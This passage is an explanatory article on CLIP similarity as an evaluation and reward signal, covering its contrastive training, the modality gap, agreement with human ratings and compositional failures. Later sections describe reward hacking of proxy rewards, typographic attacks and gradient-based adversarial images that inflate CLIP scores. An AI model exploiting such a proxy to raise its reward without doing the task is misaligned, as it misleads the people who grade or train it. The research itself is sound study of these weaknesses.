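# CLIP similarity as a reward and evaluation signal, and how it is exploited

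## What does a CLIP score measure?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Researchers soon began to use the similarity of the two vectors to measure how well an image fits a description. They use this measure to evaluate image generators and captioning systems, to steer generators, and to reward reinforcement learning agents.

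A program that searches for images with high CLIP scores can find ones that do not show what the text describes. This is partly because CLIP's training objective compares how well different captions fit an image and how well different images fit a caption, but sets no standard for how good a single match is.

### Two encoders and one number

The two networks are usually called encoders, and their output vectors are called embeddings. CLIP comes in several sizes. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes the one called ViT-B/32, whose image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and passes them through twelve layers. The text encoder also has twelve layers, and both encoders output a vector of 512 numbers. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so CLIP can compare the image and caption only through these two vectors.

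The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of those two lists. To get it, divide each embedding by its own length, so that both become arrows of length 1, then multiply them entry by entry and add up the products:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}$$

Here $f(I)$ is the image embedding and $g(T)$ is the text embedding. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

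### Two multiple-choice tests

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and describes how it is trained. Each training batch has N = 32,768 image–caption pairs. Scoring every image in the batch against every caption gives an N × N grid of similarities, a little over a billion numbers, of which only the N on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The score of image $i$ with caption $j$ is written $s_{ij}$. Training minimizes the contrastive loss, which is the average of two terms.

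In the first half each image faces all the captions in the batch, and the task is to choose the right one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

In the second half each caption faces all the images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

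The fraction in each formula is a probability, the share of the total weight that goes to the true partner. τ is the temperature, and every similarity is multiplied by the scale factor 1/τ before the comparison. Training adjusts τ along with the model's other parameters. τ starts at 0.07, a scale factor of about 14, and ends at 0.01, a scale factor of 100, which is the maximum OpenAI allowed.

Both halves of the loss depend only on differences between scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *UniCLIP* when they wanted their model to learn a threshold $b$, a similarity above which a pair would count as a match. Subtracting $b$ from every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $\exp(-b/\tau)$, which cancels. The loss is the same for every $b$, so training can't find a good one. For example, a batch in which true pairs score 0.9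 and false ones 0.7 has the same loss as a batch in which they score 0.3 and 0.1.

If one image's scores with all captions rise by the same amount, the first half of the contrastive loss does not change, because the differences between that image's scores stay the same. Only the second half goes up, because the image now scores higher on captions that belong to other images. This increase is the only thing in training that discourages master images, which are single images that score high for many unrelated captions, and it applies only to images that appear in a batch.

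The tests are also somewhat unfair, because every other caption in the batch counts as wrong even if it describes the picture well enough. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption noisy and imperfect. Its model, SigLIP, replaces the multiple-choice test with a separate yes-or-no question for each pair in the grid and adds a learned bias to the scaled similarity. With this change, a shift in all the scores no longer cancels out, and the bias sets a threshold between "no match" and "match" that CLIP doesn't have.

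### The Mona Lisa among ten titles

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) scores ten famous paintings against their titles with a larger CLIP model. The Mona Lisa scores 0.32 with "Mona Lisa" by Leonardo da Vinci. The second-highest score is 0.19, with Vermeer's "Girl with a pearl earring", and the lowest is 0.07, with Klimt's "The Kiss".

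The first two scores differ by 0.13. A scale factor of 100 turns that gap into 13, which makes the right title $e^{13}$, or about 440,000, times as probable as Vermeer's. (The published scores have two decimals, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 160,000 to 1.2 million.) At the scale factor used at the start of training, the same gap would have made the right title only about six times as probable, so the near-certainty depends on the scale factor as well as the embeddings.

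The comparison is just as lopsided from caption to image. The title "Mona Lisa" scores 0.32 with its own painting and at most 0.18 with any other image, a difference that the softmax turns into a probability ratio of about 1.2 million. One of the images that scores 0.18 is random noise.

These probabilities always depend on the list of titles. If we remove "Mona Lisa" from the ten titles and recalculate over the nine wrong ones, "Girl with a pearl earring" gets roughly 89 per cent. Its similarity score is still a poor 0.19, but that is now the highest on the list. Someone who looks only at the percentages would take this for a fairly confident identification.

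This is why CLIP scores are best used relative to one another. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) separates the score of a caption with a matching image, its score with a similar but wrong image, and the difference between the two. It emphasizes the difference because people mostly use CLIP for comparisons, such as choosing a class for an image or finding an image for a query.

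### Why good matches stop near 0.3

The Mona Lisa's 0.32 is about as high as an ordinary image scores. The ten paintings score between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. Hessel and colleagues, using the smaller ViT-B/32, generally found values from about zero to 0.4 and never a negative one. A score of 0.32 corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees, so an image and its correct caption are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The best wrong title, at 0.19, is at 79 degrees, only eight degrees further away.

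The ceiling is low because image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate areas. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*, a modality being a kind of data such as images or text. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions, averaged the embeddings in each group, and found that the two averages were 0.82 apart, for embeddings on a sphere of radius 1.

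Freiberger and colleagues attribute the ceiling of 0.3 to this gap, but the distance between the centres accounts for perhaps half of the squared distance between paired embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, that squared distance is $2-2s$, so a pair that scores 0.3 has a squared distance of 1.4. The average over many true pairs is exactly the squared distance between the two centres plus the scatter of individual pairs around that offset. The centres contribute 0.82², or 0.67. The remaining 0.7 or so is scatter, because captions land somewhat away from where their pictures would put them even after allowing for the gap.

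Researchers still disagree about why training leaves the gap open. Liang and colleagues attributed it to both initialisation and the loss. Freshly initialised encoders each map all their inputs into a narrow cone, and the two cones point in different directions. But when they reduced a model's gap to 0.04 before training, training widened it to 0.75. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the difference between modalities by giving two encoders identical starting weights and feeding both of them images of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP ends up with, the two encoders' embeddings overlapped at first but separated as soon as training began. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) still lists half a dozen candidate causes, including the temperature and the unequal amounts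 of information in images and captions.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation that bears most directly on the score. The loss is smallest when each image lies exactly on top of its caption, but it is already close to zero once every image is nearer to its own caption than to any other. By then the gradient has nearly vanished too, so training does little more to pull images and captions together. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training ends with a gap at right angles to all the differences within each group. Such a gap lowers every image–text score by the same amount, and a uniform shift cancels out of the loss.

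### CLIPScore and its relatives

In 2021 Hessel and colleagues turned the similarity into a metric for image captions, with the name CLIPScore. For a caption embedding $c$ and an image embedding $v$ it is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of each caption before embedding it, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. They multiplied the cosine similarity by 2.5 to make scores easier to read, stretching the usual range of 0–0.4 to roughly 0–1. This doesn't change rankings, and any cosine above 0.4 gives a CLIPScore above 1. They warn that the factor fits only ViT-B/32, since other versions of CLIP may spread their scores differently.

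Later papers use the name "CLIPScore" but not always the original formula. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses it for the plain cosine, computed with a variant of CLIP that accepts long prompts. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports the cosine times 100. A similarity of 0.32 can therefore be reported as 0.32, 0.80 or 32, and scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same scaling and the same CLIP model.

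### From grading to optimisation

People put the score to work in several ways, which differ in how hard the procedure searches for high values. In rising order:

1. Grading finished work. The image or caption exists before anyone computes a score, so nothing in it is there for the sake of the score. This was the purpose of CLIPScore, and how well it agrees with people is an empirical matter.
2. Picking the best of many samples. A generator makes a batch of images for one prompt, and the program keeps the highest scorer. *CARINOX* (2025), a method that searches over the random noise from which a generator starts, counts CLIPScore among the available reward models for this kind of work, next to successors that other groups retrained on human preferences.
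3. Guidance. Both encoders are differentiable, so a program can compute in which direction to change a half-finished image to raise its score. CLIP guidance nudges the generator in that direction at each step.
4. Training a model. Here the score changes the weights of a generator, a captioner or an agent, and the effect carries over to everything the model does afterwards. Hessel and colleagues already suggested CLIPScore as a reinforcement-learning reward for literal captions.
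5. Direct optimisation of pixels. Freiberger and colleagues, in one of their methods, start from a random image and follow the gradient for 1,000 steps. At 336 by 336 pixels in three colours, that leaves 338,688 values free to move, with no generator to keep the result looking like a picture.

The order is rough, because the best of a million samples may well be under more optimization pressure than an image after a few light steps of guidance.

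From the second use onwards, the CLIP score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of their actual goal. That goal is an image that shows what the text describes, or an agent that does what the instruction demands. Reward hacking is raising the proxy while the intended result stalls or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a typical course, in which both quantities rise at first, then the true one drops while the proxy keeps climbing.

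Skalse and colleagues also give a strict test, by which a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two options in the opposite order from the true goal. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for the attic. It will prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. The CLIP score fails this test on the artwork data. For the caption "Mona Lisa" by Leonardo da Vinci, the random noise scores 0.18, while *The Last Supper*, which is at least by Leonardo, scores 0.17. But the test is so strict that failing it is weak evidence against CLIP in particular. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose freely among all possible ways of acting, including random ones, no proxy passes except in trivial cases, such as a constant reward or one that ranks everything exactly as the true goal does.

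*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition that fits the practical problem better. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a *base policy*, the way of acting that the designer had in mind. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and the true reward falls below what the base policy achieved. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as the usual result of strongly optimising an imperfect proxy.

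For CLIP, the counterpart of the base policy is the distribution of ordinary images and captions on the web, where training pushed the scores of matching pairs above those of mismatched pairs. The best of sixteen samples from a decent generator will usually still resemble those web images. An image made by optimizing the pixels of random noise may not, and no training batch compared such an image with real ones for a caption.

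## How well does the score agree with people?

A high CLIP score usually means that an image and a caption match, provided neither has been optimised against the score. The score reliably separates a photograph's own caption from one written for a different photograph. It is much worse at ranking several images that all roughly fit the same prompt, which is usually the comparison that matters with modern image generators. The score also barely changes when a caption swaps who does what to whom, and an apple with "iPod" written on it can score higher as an iPod than as an apple.

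### Captions of photographs

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded an automatic caption by comparing it with reference captions that people had written for the same image. CLIPScore needs only the image, not the references. Hessel and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well CLIPScore and the older metrics agreed with three collections of human ratings. Kendall's τ is the number of caption pairs that the metric and the raters ranked in the same order, minus the number they ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random scores.

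| Collection | Human judgements | CLIPScore | Best earlier metric | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 17,000 expert ratings from 1 to 4 | 0.512 | 0.501 | 0.439 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 145,000 yes-or-no votes from crowdworkers | 0.344 | 0.295 | 0.246 |
| Composite | 12,000 ratings | 0.538 | 0.524 | 0.377 |

CLIPScore agrees with people much better than CIDEr, a standard metric of the time that counts the word sequences a caption shares with the references. It leads the best earlier metric by only 0.01 on two of the three collections, but that metric needed four or five references per image. CLIPScore's main advance was therefore that it needed no references.

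Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.51 means that CLIPScore and the raters agree on the order of about three pairs in four. People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *VCRScore* (Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma, 2024), four people rated the same 600 captions twice, three months apart, and each person's two sets of ratings agreed at a τ of between 0.46 and 0.73. The captions and scale differed from those behind the 0.51, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even a perfect metric would score well below 1.

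Hessel and colleagues also checked whether CLIP had memorised the test images. They collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, had two captioning systems describe each one, and voted on which description was more accurate. CLIPScore gave the preferred description the higher score in 86 per cent of cases. The raters agreed 93 per cent of the time, and always picking the shorter caption would have been right 72 per cent of the time. Another test paired each of 32,000 true captions with a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher 87 per cent of the time.

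Pascal-50S, a dataset of 4,000 caption pairs with 48 human votes on each, shows the limits more clearly. When one of the two captions belonged to a different image, CLIPScore agreed with the majority 99.3 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 70.4 per cent for two machine-written captions of the same image, and to 56.5 per cent for two correct captions written by people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The older metrics also did badly on the pairs of correct captions, with none above 66 per cent. The voters saw a reference caption instead of the image, which may have made their choices harder to predict from the image.

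Results were mixed for captions that do more than describe a photograph. CLIPScore reached a τ of 0.48 on 2,800 ratings of alt text, the descriptions that Twitter users attach to images for blind readers. The best metric that relied only on references reached 0.15, mainly because it had only the tweets themselves to use as references.

On news captions, however, CLIPScore picked the better caption only 65 per cent of the time over 2,100 human comparisons, against 93 per cent for METEOR, an old word-matching metric. News captions contain many facts that aren't in the picture. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while annotators preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The room was in a home on a tour by that organisation, which can't be determined from the image alone.

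CLIPScore also strongly favours literal descriptions. When people compared a plain caption with a livelier one written in a given mood, they found the livelier one more engaging 65 per cent of the time, but CLIPScore scored the plain one higher 80 per cent of the time.

### Generated images

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP scores with choices made in a public chat channel, where users type a prompt and a bot returns several images, usually four. The researchers counted the image a user sent back for refinement as the preferred one. In 5,000 of these choices, CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model than the one behind CLIPScore, gave its highest score to the preferred image 32.9 per cent of the time. Guessing would pick that image 26.1 per cent of the time, and a human judge picked it 42.0 per cent of the time.

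CLIP's result is therefore a bit over two fifths of the way from guessing to a human judge's. But a model that rates how attractive an image is without seeing the prompt got 31.4 per cent, so access to the prompt may have helped CLIP very little. This is a somewhat harsh test for a measure of fit between image and text, because all the images came from the same prompt and users were free to choose whichever looked best.

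Agreement with CLIPScore is still low when raters are asked specifically how well a generated image matches its prompt. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists results for three collections of such ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. CLIPScore gets 0.30 on TIFA160 (800 images), 0.17 on GenAI-Bench (9,600 images) and 0.06 on the test images of RichHF-18K (955 images). The last figure may understate the agreement, because a different correlation measure, computed after fitting a curve to the scores, gives 0.30 for the same images.

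Studies of narrower subjects mostly agree:

- *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) had experts rate illustrations of simplified texts. The correlation between CLIPScore and their ratings of text–image fit was 0.13, or 0.17 after correcting for how strict each expert was.
- *CulturalFrames* (2025) tested six metrics on prompts about different cultures and found that CLIPScore consistently did poorly. The best metric reached only 0.31 on overall ratings, but human raters reached only 0.42 with one another.
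- *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) followed images through five rounds of AI editing and found a correlation of 0.42 with human quality ratings. This is better than in the other studies, yet the average CLIPScore rose slightly over the five rounds while the human ratings fell by 44 per cent.

That last result is less surprising given that CLIPScore was meant to measure only how well an image fits its text. An image can get uglier and less authentic while still containing everything the text names, so a rising average score is poor evidence that images are getting better.

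Agreement is probably so much lower here than in 2021 because the task has changed. The 2021 collections included many captions that were plainly wrong, and the lowest grade in Flickr8K-Expert was for captions unrelated to the image. A decent image generator rarely produces something unrelated to its prompt. Its bad images differ from its good ones by a missing object, a wrong colour or a wrong number, and CLIPScore's accuracy on Pascal-50S had already dropped sharply when both captions belonged to the image. The choice of statistic doesn't explain the lower agreement, since Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data.

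The score still works for coarse questions. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) uses it to measure how well what infants see matches the speech they hear. As a check, human annotators matched images with utterances, choosing among four options each time. They were right more often when the correct pair had a higher CLIP score, and a score of about 0.25 marked the start of good matches for both people and CLIP.

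### Who does what to whom

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test from 400 sets of two images and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and each caption fits only one of the images. There are three ways to score a model:

| | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Chance | Crowdworkers |
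|---|---|---|---|
| Right caption for both images | 30.75% | 25% | 89.5% |
| Right image for both captions | 10.5% | 25% | 88.5% |
| Everything right | 8% | 16.67% | 85.5% |

The second row matters most for image generation, because a program that keeps the best of several samples is also choosing an image for a caption. CLIP is well below chance there, but this doesn't mean it usually picks the wrong image. If reordering the words hardly changes the scores, the same image wins for both captions. CLIP is then right for one caption and wrong for the other, which the test counts as a failure.

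On one group of 26 examples, CLIP found the right captions about as often as people did. The group includes the captions "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". These use different forms of the same words, such as "watch" and "watching", so a model that ignored word order could still tell the captions apart.

Winoground is small, and some of its examples also require common sense or noticing small details. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) therefore built a much larger test, with more than 50,000 cases, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A bag of words is the words of a text without their order. In one part of the test, the model has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" for a picture of a grazing horse. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. CLIP's average accuracy was 61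 per cent for verbs like this one and 56 per cent for spatial relations such as "behind". It scored 62 per cent when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, for example by describing a crouched cat and an open door as an open cat and a crouched door.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training. When they scrambled the words of every caption in two standard datasets, most models still matched images and captions almost as well as before. The contrastive loss rewards this kind of matching. If a picture shows a horse eating grass, the other captions in the batch probably don't describe grass eating a horse, so the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right one.

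They tested this explanation by training CLIP further on batches that included rearranged captions and very similar images. Accuracy rose from 63 to 81 per cent on relations and from 62 to 71 per cent on attributes. On one dataset, accuracy at picking the original caption over four scrambled versions rose from 46 to 86 per cent. This suggests that CLIP can learn about word order if its training requires it.

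CLIP's embeddings already contain much of the missing information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. On three datasets, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped between 50 and 56 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings alone to name the colour of a given object. On one of these datasets, it was right 96 per cent of the time, with eight colours to choose from. The same method was right 100 per cent of the time on text embeddings.

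Each encoder records which colour goes with which object, but the two encoders do it in ways that don't line up, so cosine similarity misses the pairing. Koishigarina and colleagues recovered a good part of the lost ability by applying one learned linear transformation to the text embeddings, without retraining either encoder. For simple scenes, the fault therefore seems to lie in how the embeddings are compared, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues had suspected that CLIP couldn't encode order at all. The plain CLIP score still has this fault because it uses that comparison.

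### Negation and counting

A caption such as "a street without cars" poses a similar problem, because captions that contain the word "cars" usually accompany pictures of cars. Web captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture, so the training data has few examples from which CLIP could learn what "without" means. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tested CLIP and related models on NegBench, a large collection of captions and search queries that contain negation (*Vision-language models do not understand negation*, 2025). The models often did no better than chance. Further training on synthetic captions with negation improved CLIP considerably, much as training on rearranged captions had improved its handling of word order.

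CLIP also has trouble with numbers. One Winoground pair has "three people and two windows" in one caption and "two people and three windows" in the other, which are the same words in a different order. But CLIP struggles to count even when no words change places. In OpenAI's original 2021 tests, CLIP had to count the objects in computer-generated scenes by choosing among captions with different numbers. It was about 18 percentage points less accurate than a simple classifier built on an ordinary image-recognition network. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the task, which CLIP had not, but CLIP won on many other tasks under the same conditions.

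When an image generator is asked for five apples, the CLIP score does little to penalize an image with four or six. All three images contain apples, and their scores may differ more because of lighting or composition than because of the number.

### Words written in the picture

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, photographed a Granny Smith apple and had CLIP choose a label for it. CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6 per cent and "iPod" 0.4 per cent. When they stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" handwritten on it to the apple, the probability of "iPod" rose to 99.7 per cent and that of "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1 per cent. They called this a typographic attack.

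These percentages exaggerate the change in the underlying scores, for the same reason as with the Mona Lisa. If the scale factor was 100, the note shifted the gap between the two labels' CLIP scores by about 0.12. That is still a large shift, nearly as large as the gap between the Mona Lisa's own title and the highest-scoring wrong title.

CLIP learned to read because reading helps with its training task. Many web images are book covers, product photographs, posters or adverts, and their captions often repeat words visible in the picture. If a caption names a lens maker and one image in the batch shows that name on a lens, CLIP can easily find the right pair by matching the letters. The loss is equally low whether the model recognised the lens or read the label.

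In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. About half of the images contained text, and the captions often repeated it. The team then trained new models on different subsets of the data. Models trained on captions that repeated the text readily became biased towards written words and were worse at learning what else the images showed. The makers of LAION had kept only images and captions with a sufficiently high CLIP score. This probably increased the share of captions that repeat text in the image, since a model that recognises written words gives those captions high scores.

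In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, located the parts of CLIP that do the reading. They looked at attention heads, small units that each gather information from selected parts of the image, in the last fifth of the image encoder's layers. Their method has three steps:

1. For each head, train a small network that breaks the head's output down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time.
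2. Compare the images that activate each feature. An object feature responds to images that look alike, such as Siamese cats. A reading feature responds to images that have nothing in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Heads with mostly reading features are the reading heads. (A second way of finding them measures how much of a feature's response comes from the parts of the image that contain text.)
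3. In the reading heads, cut off the information that flows from the image patches into the final embedding.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five open versions of CLIP. On one set of images with misleading words, the models' average accuracy at naming the object rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent. On three other sets, it rose from 55–58 per cent to 70–75 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent. A gentler version, which shuts off a reading head only when its response to an image is unusually strong, cut that loss to 0.2 points and kept most of the benefit.

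This is good evidence that a limited set of heads causes much of the problem. But these accuracies are for naming objects, and a better classifier isn't automatically better at scoring generated images. Suppressing the heads that respond to written words would make the score less vulnerable to stray words but less useful for prompts that ask for text, such as a shop sign that reads "Open".

### Question-answering metrics

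Newer metrics use a vision-language model that, unlike CLIP, processes an image and a text together and can answer questions about them. VQAScore, from 2024, is the probability that the model answers "yes" to a single question, whether the image shows what the caption describes. Other metrics, such as TIFA and DSG, break the caption into small questions ("Is there a dog?", "Is the dog brown?") and combine the answers.

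Ramos and colleagues compared these approaches on the three collections of human ratings described above. Their own metric, DEPICT, combines one overall question with many small ones. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3.5-27B are vision-language models from 2025 and 2026.

| Metric | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| VQAScore, original model | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
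| VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

VQAScore's correlation with human ratings is more than twice CLIPScore's on every collection, even with its original model. Retraining CLIP on human preferences closes only part of the gap. PickScore, which was trained this way, has correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. The question-answering metrics also tend to improve with a better underlying model, although VQAScore got slightly worse on TIFA160.

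They have largely overcome the problem with word order too. With Qwen3.5-27B, VQAScore gets everything right on 75.5 per cent of the Winoground examples, compared with 8 per cent for CLIP in 2022 and 85.5 per cent for crowdworkers.

Some of them still handle negation badly. For a caption that says there is no dog, a metric may generate the question "Is there a dog?" and count "yes" as the right answer, because it expects "yes" to every question. Ramos and colleagues found that a metric of this type got only 19 per cent on multiple-choice questions from NegBench, below the 25 per cent that guessing would give. VQAScore got 85 per cent with the same model, because its single question includes the whole caption, including the negation. DEPICT got 87 per cent. It has the model answer each small question from the caption as well as from the image, and gives a higher score when the two answers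 agree.

A question-answering metric can also fail when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or the question doesn't require it. *KnowVis* (2026) tests whether generated images are factually accurate in natural science, formal science and human civilisation. In formal science, CLIPScore's correlation with human judgements was about −0.1, and VQAScore's was close to zero. VQAScore's correlation was no higher than 0.25 in any of the three fields, and in one it was slightly lower than CLIPScore's. The benchmark's own metric, which uses questions written to test the facts in each prompt, had the highest correlation in all three.

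Papers still report CLIP scores. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment*, describe CLIPScore as widely adopted for evaluating captions, and *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025) includes it among its caption metrics. For image generation, *KnowVis*, *LogicVal* and the scientific-image benchmark *SciIR* include it in their 2026 comparisons, but each also proposes its own metric that is meant to do better.

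Part of the score's appeal is surely that it takes little compute. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card in 2021, while DEPICT needs a large model to write a list of questions and answer each one twice.

Gomes and colleagues recompute CLIPScore repeatedly, each time hiding random words of the caption and random parts of the image. If the score tends to rise when a particular word is hidden, that word is probably wrong. They found that this simple method could compete with more specialised ones at finding the wrong word in a caption. The spread of the recomputed scores also gives a rough idea of how far to trust the original score.

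## What does an image optimised for its CLIP score look like?

When a program changes an image to raise its CLIP score, the result usually looks like coloured noise or looks the same as the starting photograph. It looks like the thing described only if researchers retrain CLIP or change how the program searches.

The question came up in an online debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One participant suggested finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat to people. If it did, the participant argued, then by analogy a world that an AI system rated as perfect might also be pretty good. CLIP suits this test well because it can score an image against any description.

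### Following the gradient

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a list of 150,528 numbers. A program can compute how much the CLIP score would change if any one of these numbers went up slightly. The 150,528 slopes together are the gradient. Gradient ascent moves every number a little in the direction that raises the score, computes the gradient again and repeats:

$$I\leftarrow I+\alpha\,\nabla_I\,s(I,T)$$

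Here α is the step size. The text $T$ and CLIP's weights stay fixed, and only the pixels change.

Researchers use this procedure both to attack photographs and to search freely. In an attack, the program can change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, so the result shows how far the score can move while the photograph still looks the same to a person. In a free search, the program starts from noise or plain grey and can change the pixels a great deal, so only this method can answer the question about the most cat-like image. Either method can produce an adversarial image, one that a model scores in a way no human viewer would.

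Attacks work because there are so many pixels. If $g_k$ is the slope for value $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the change to that value, the effect of a small change is approximately

$$s(I+\delta,T)-s(I,T)\approx\sum_k g_k\,\delta_k\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_k|g_k|$$

The program reaches the upper limit by moving every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the score. To raise the score by 0.1, about a third of what a good match gets, each value has to add less than a millionth on average.

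### Small changes to a photograph

A week after OpenAI released CLIP, Stanislav Fort tried such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog" (*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, 2021). CLIP chose the right label for 87 per cent of the unaltered pictures. Fort then picked a wrong label and altered the pictures by following the gradient of that label's probability. Fewer than 100 steps were typically enough to push it above 90 per cent, and the altered pictures still looked much like the originals.

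The scale factor turns a small lead in CLIP score into a high probability. At a factor of 100, a label reaches 90 per cent if its score is 0.044 higher than that of each of the other nine.

Fort also tested whether CLIP would still misclassify the altered pictures when the labels were reworded. CLIP classified an airplane picture altered to match "frog" as "toad" when he replaced all ten labels with near-synonyms. Another airplane picture, altered to match "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the original matched "vehicle that flies in the air", though the effect was much weaker with vague descriptions like these. Fort concluded that CLIP matches the altered picture to the broad concept, and that the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of one label.

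The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that the attack isn't tied to one word, but much of the carry-over follows from the text encoder, which gives similar embeddings to "frog" and "toad". Suppose the cosine similarity of the two labels is 0.9. If an attack moves the image embedding straight towards "frog" and raises that score by 0.1, the score for "toad" rises by about 0.09, whatever is in the picture. A long description of a deer is probably further from the word "deer", so we'd expect a weaker effect. The attack has moved the image embedding to the right part of CLIP's embedding space, but this doesn't show that the picture contains anything frog-like.

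Two months later, Fort found in *Pixels still beat text* that pixel changes could override even a label written on a sticker in the picture.

For anyone who grades with CLIP, the size of the change in the score matters more than a flipped label. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, measured this change on an image-editing benchmark that pairs each photograph with a text describing the desired result. They used ViT-B/32 to score the unedited photographs, random noise, and edits made by Imagic, a strong editing system. They then tried to lower the scores of the edits and raise those of the photographs and noise, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 of the full brightness range.

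| Images | CLIP score before attack | CLIP score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Unedited photographs | 0.274 | 0.355 |
| Random noise | 0.203 | 0.304 |

Attacked noise scored as high as a real edit, and attacked photographs, which don't show the requested change, scored 0.05 higher than the edit. Before the attack, the edits scored only 0.029 higher than the unedited photographs. The attack raised scores by 0.08 to 0.10, roughly three times that difference. An image editor trained or selected on this score could therefore raise it more by adding invisible pixel patterns than by making the edit.

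### Starting from noise

Optimising an image against ordinary CLIP with few limits on how it can change mostly produces noise. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a grey image with faint noise and took 500 steps to bring it closer to a text, a procedure they call text inversion. The texts named things such as famous paintings and well-known people. A loose limit on the total change let the image change by an average of about a quarter of the brightness range. Ordinary CLIP produced what they call adversarial noise.

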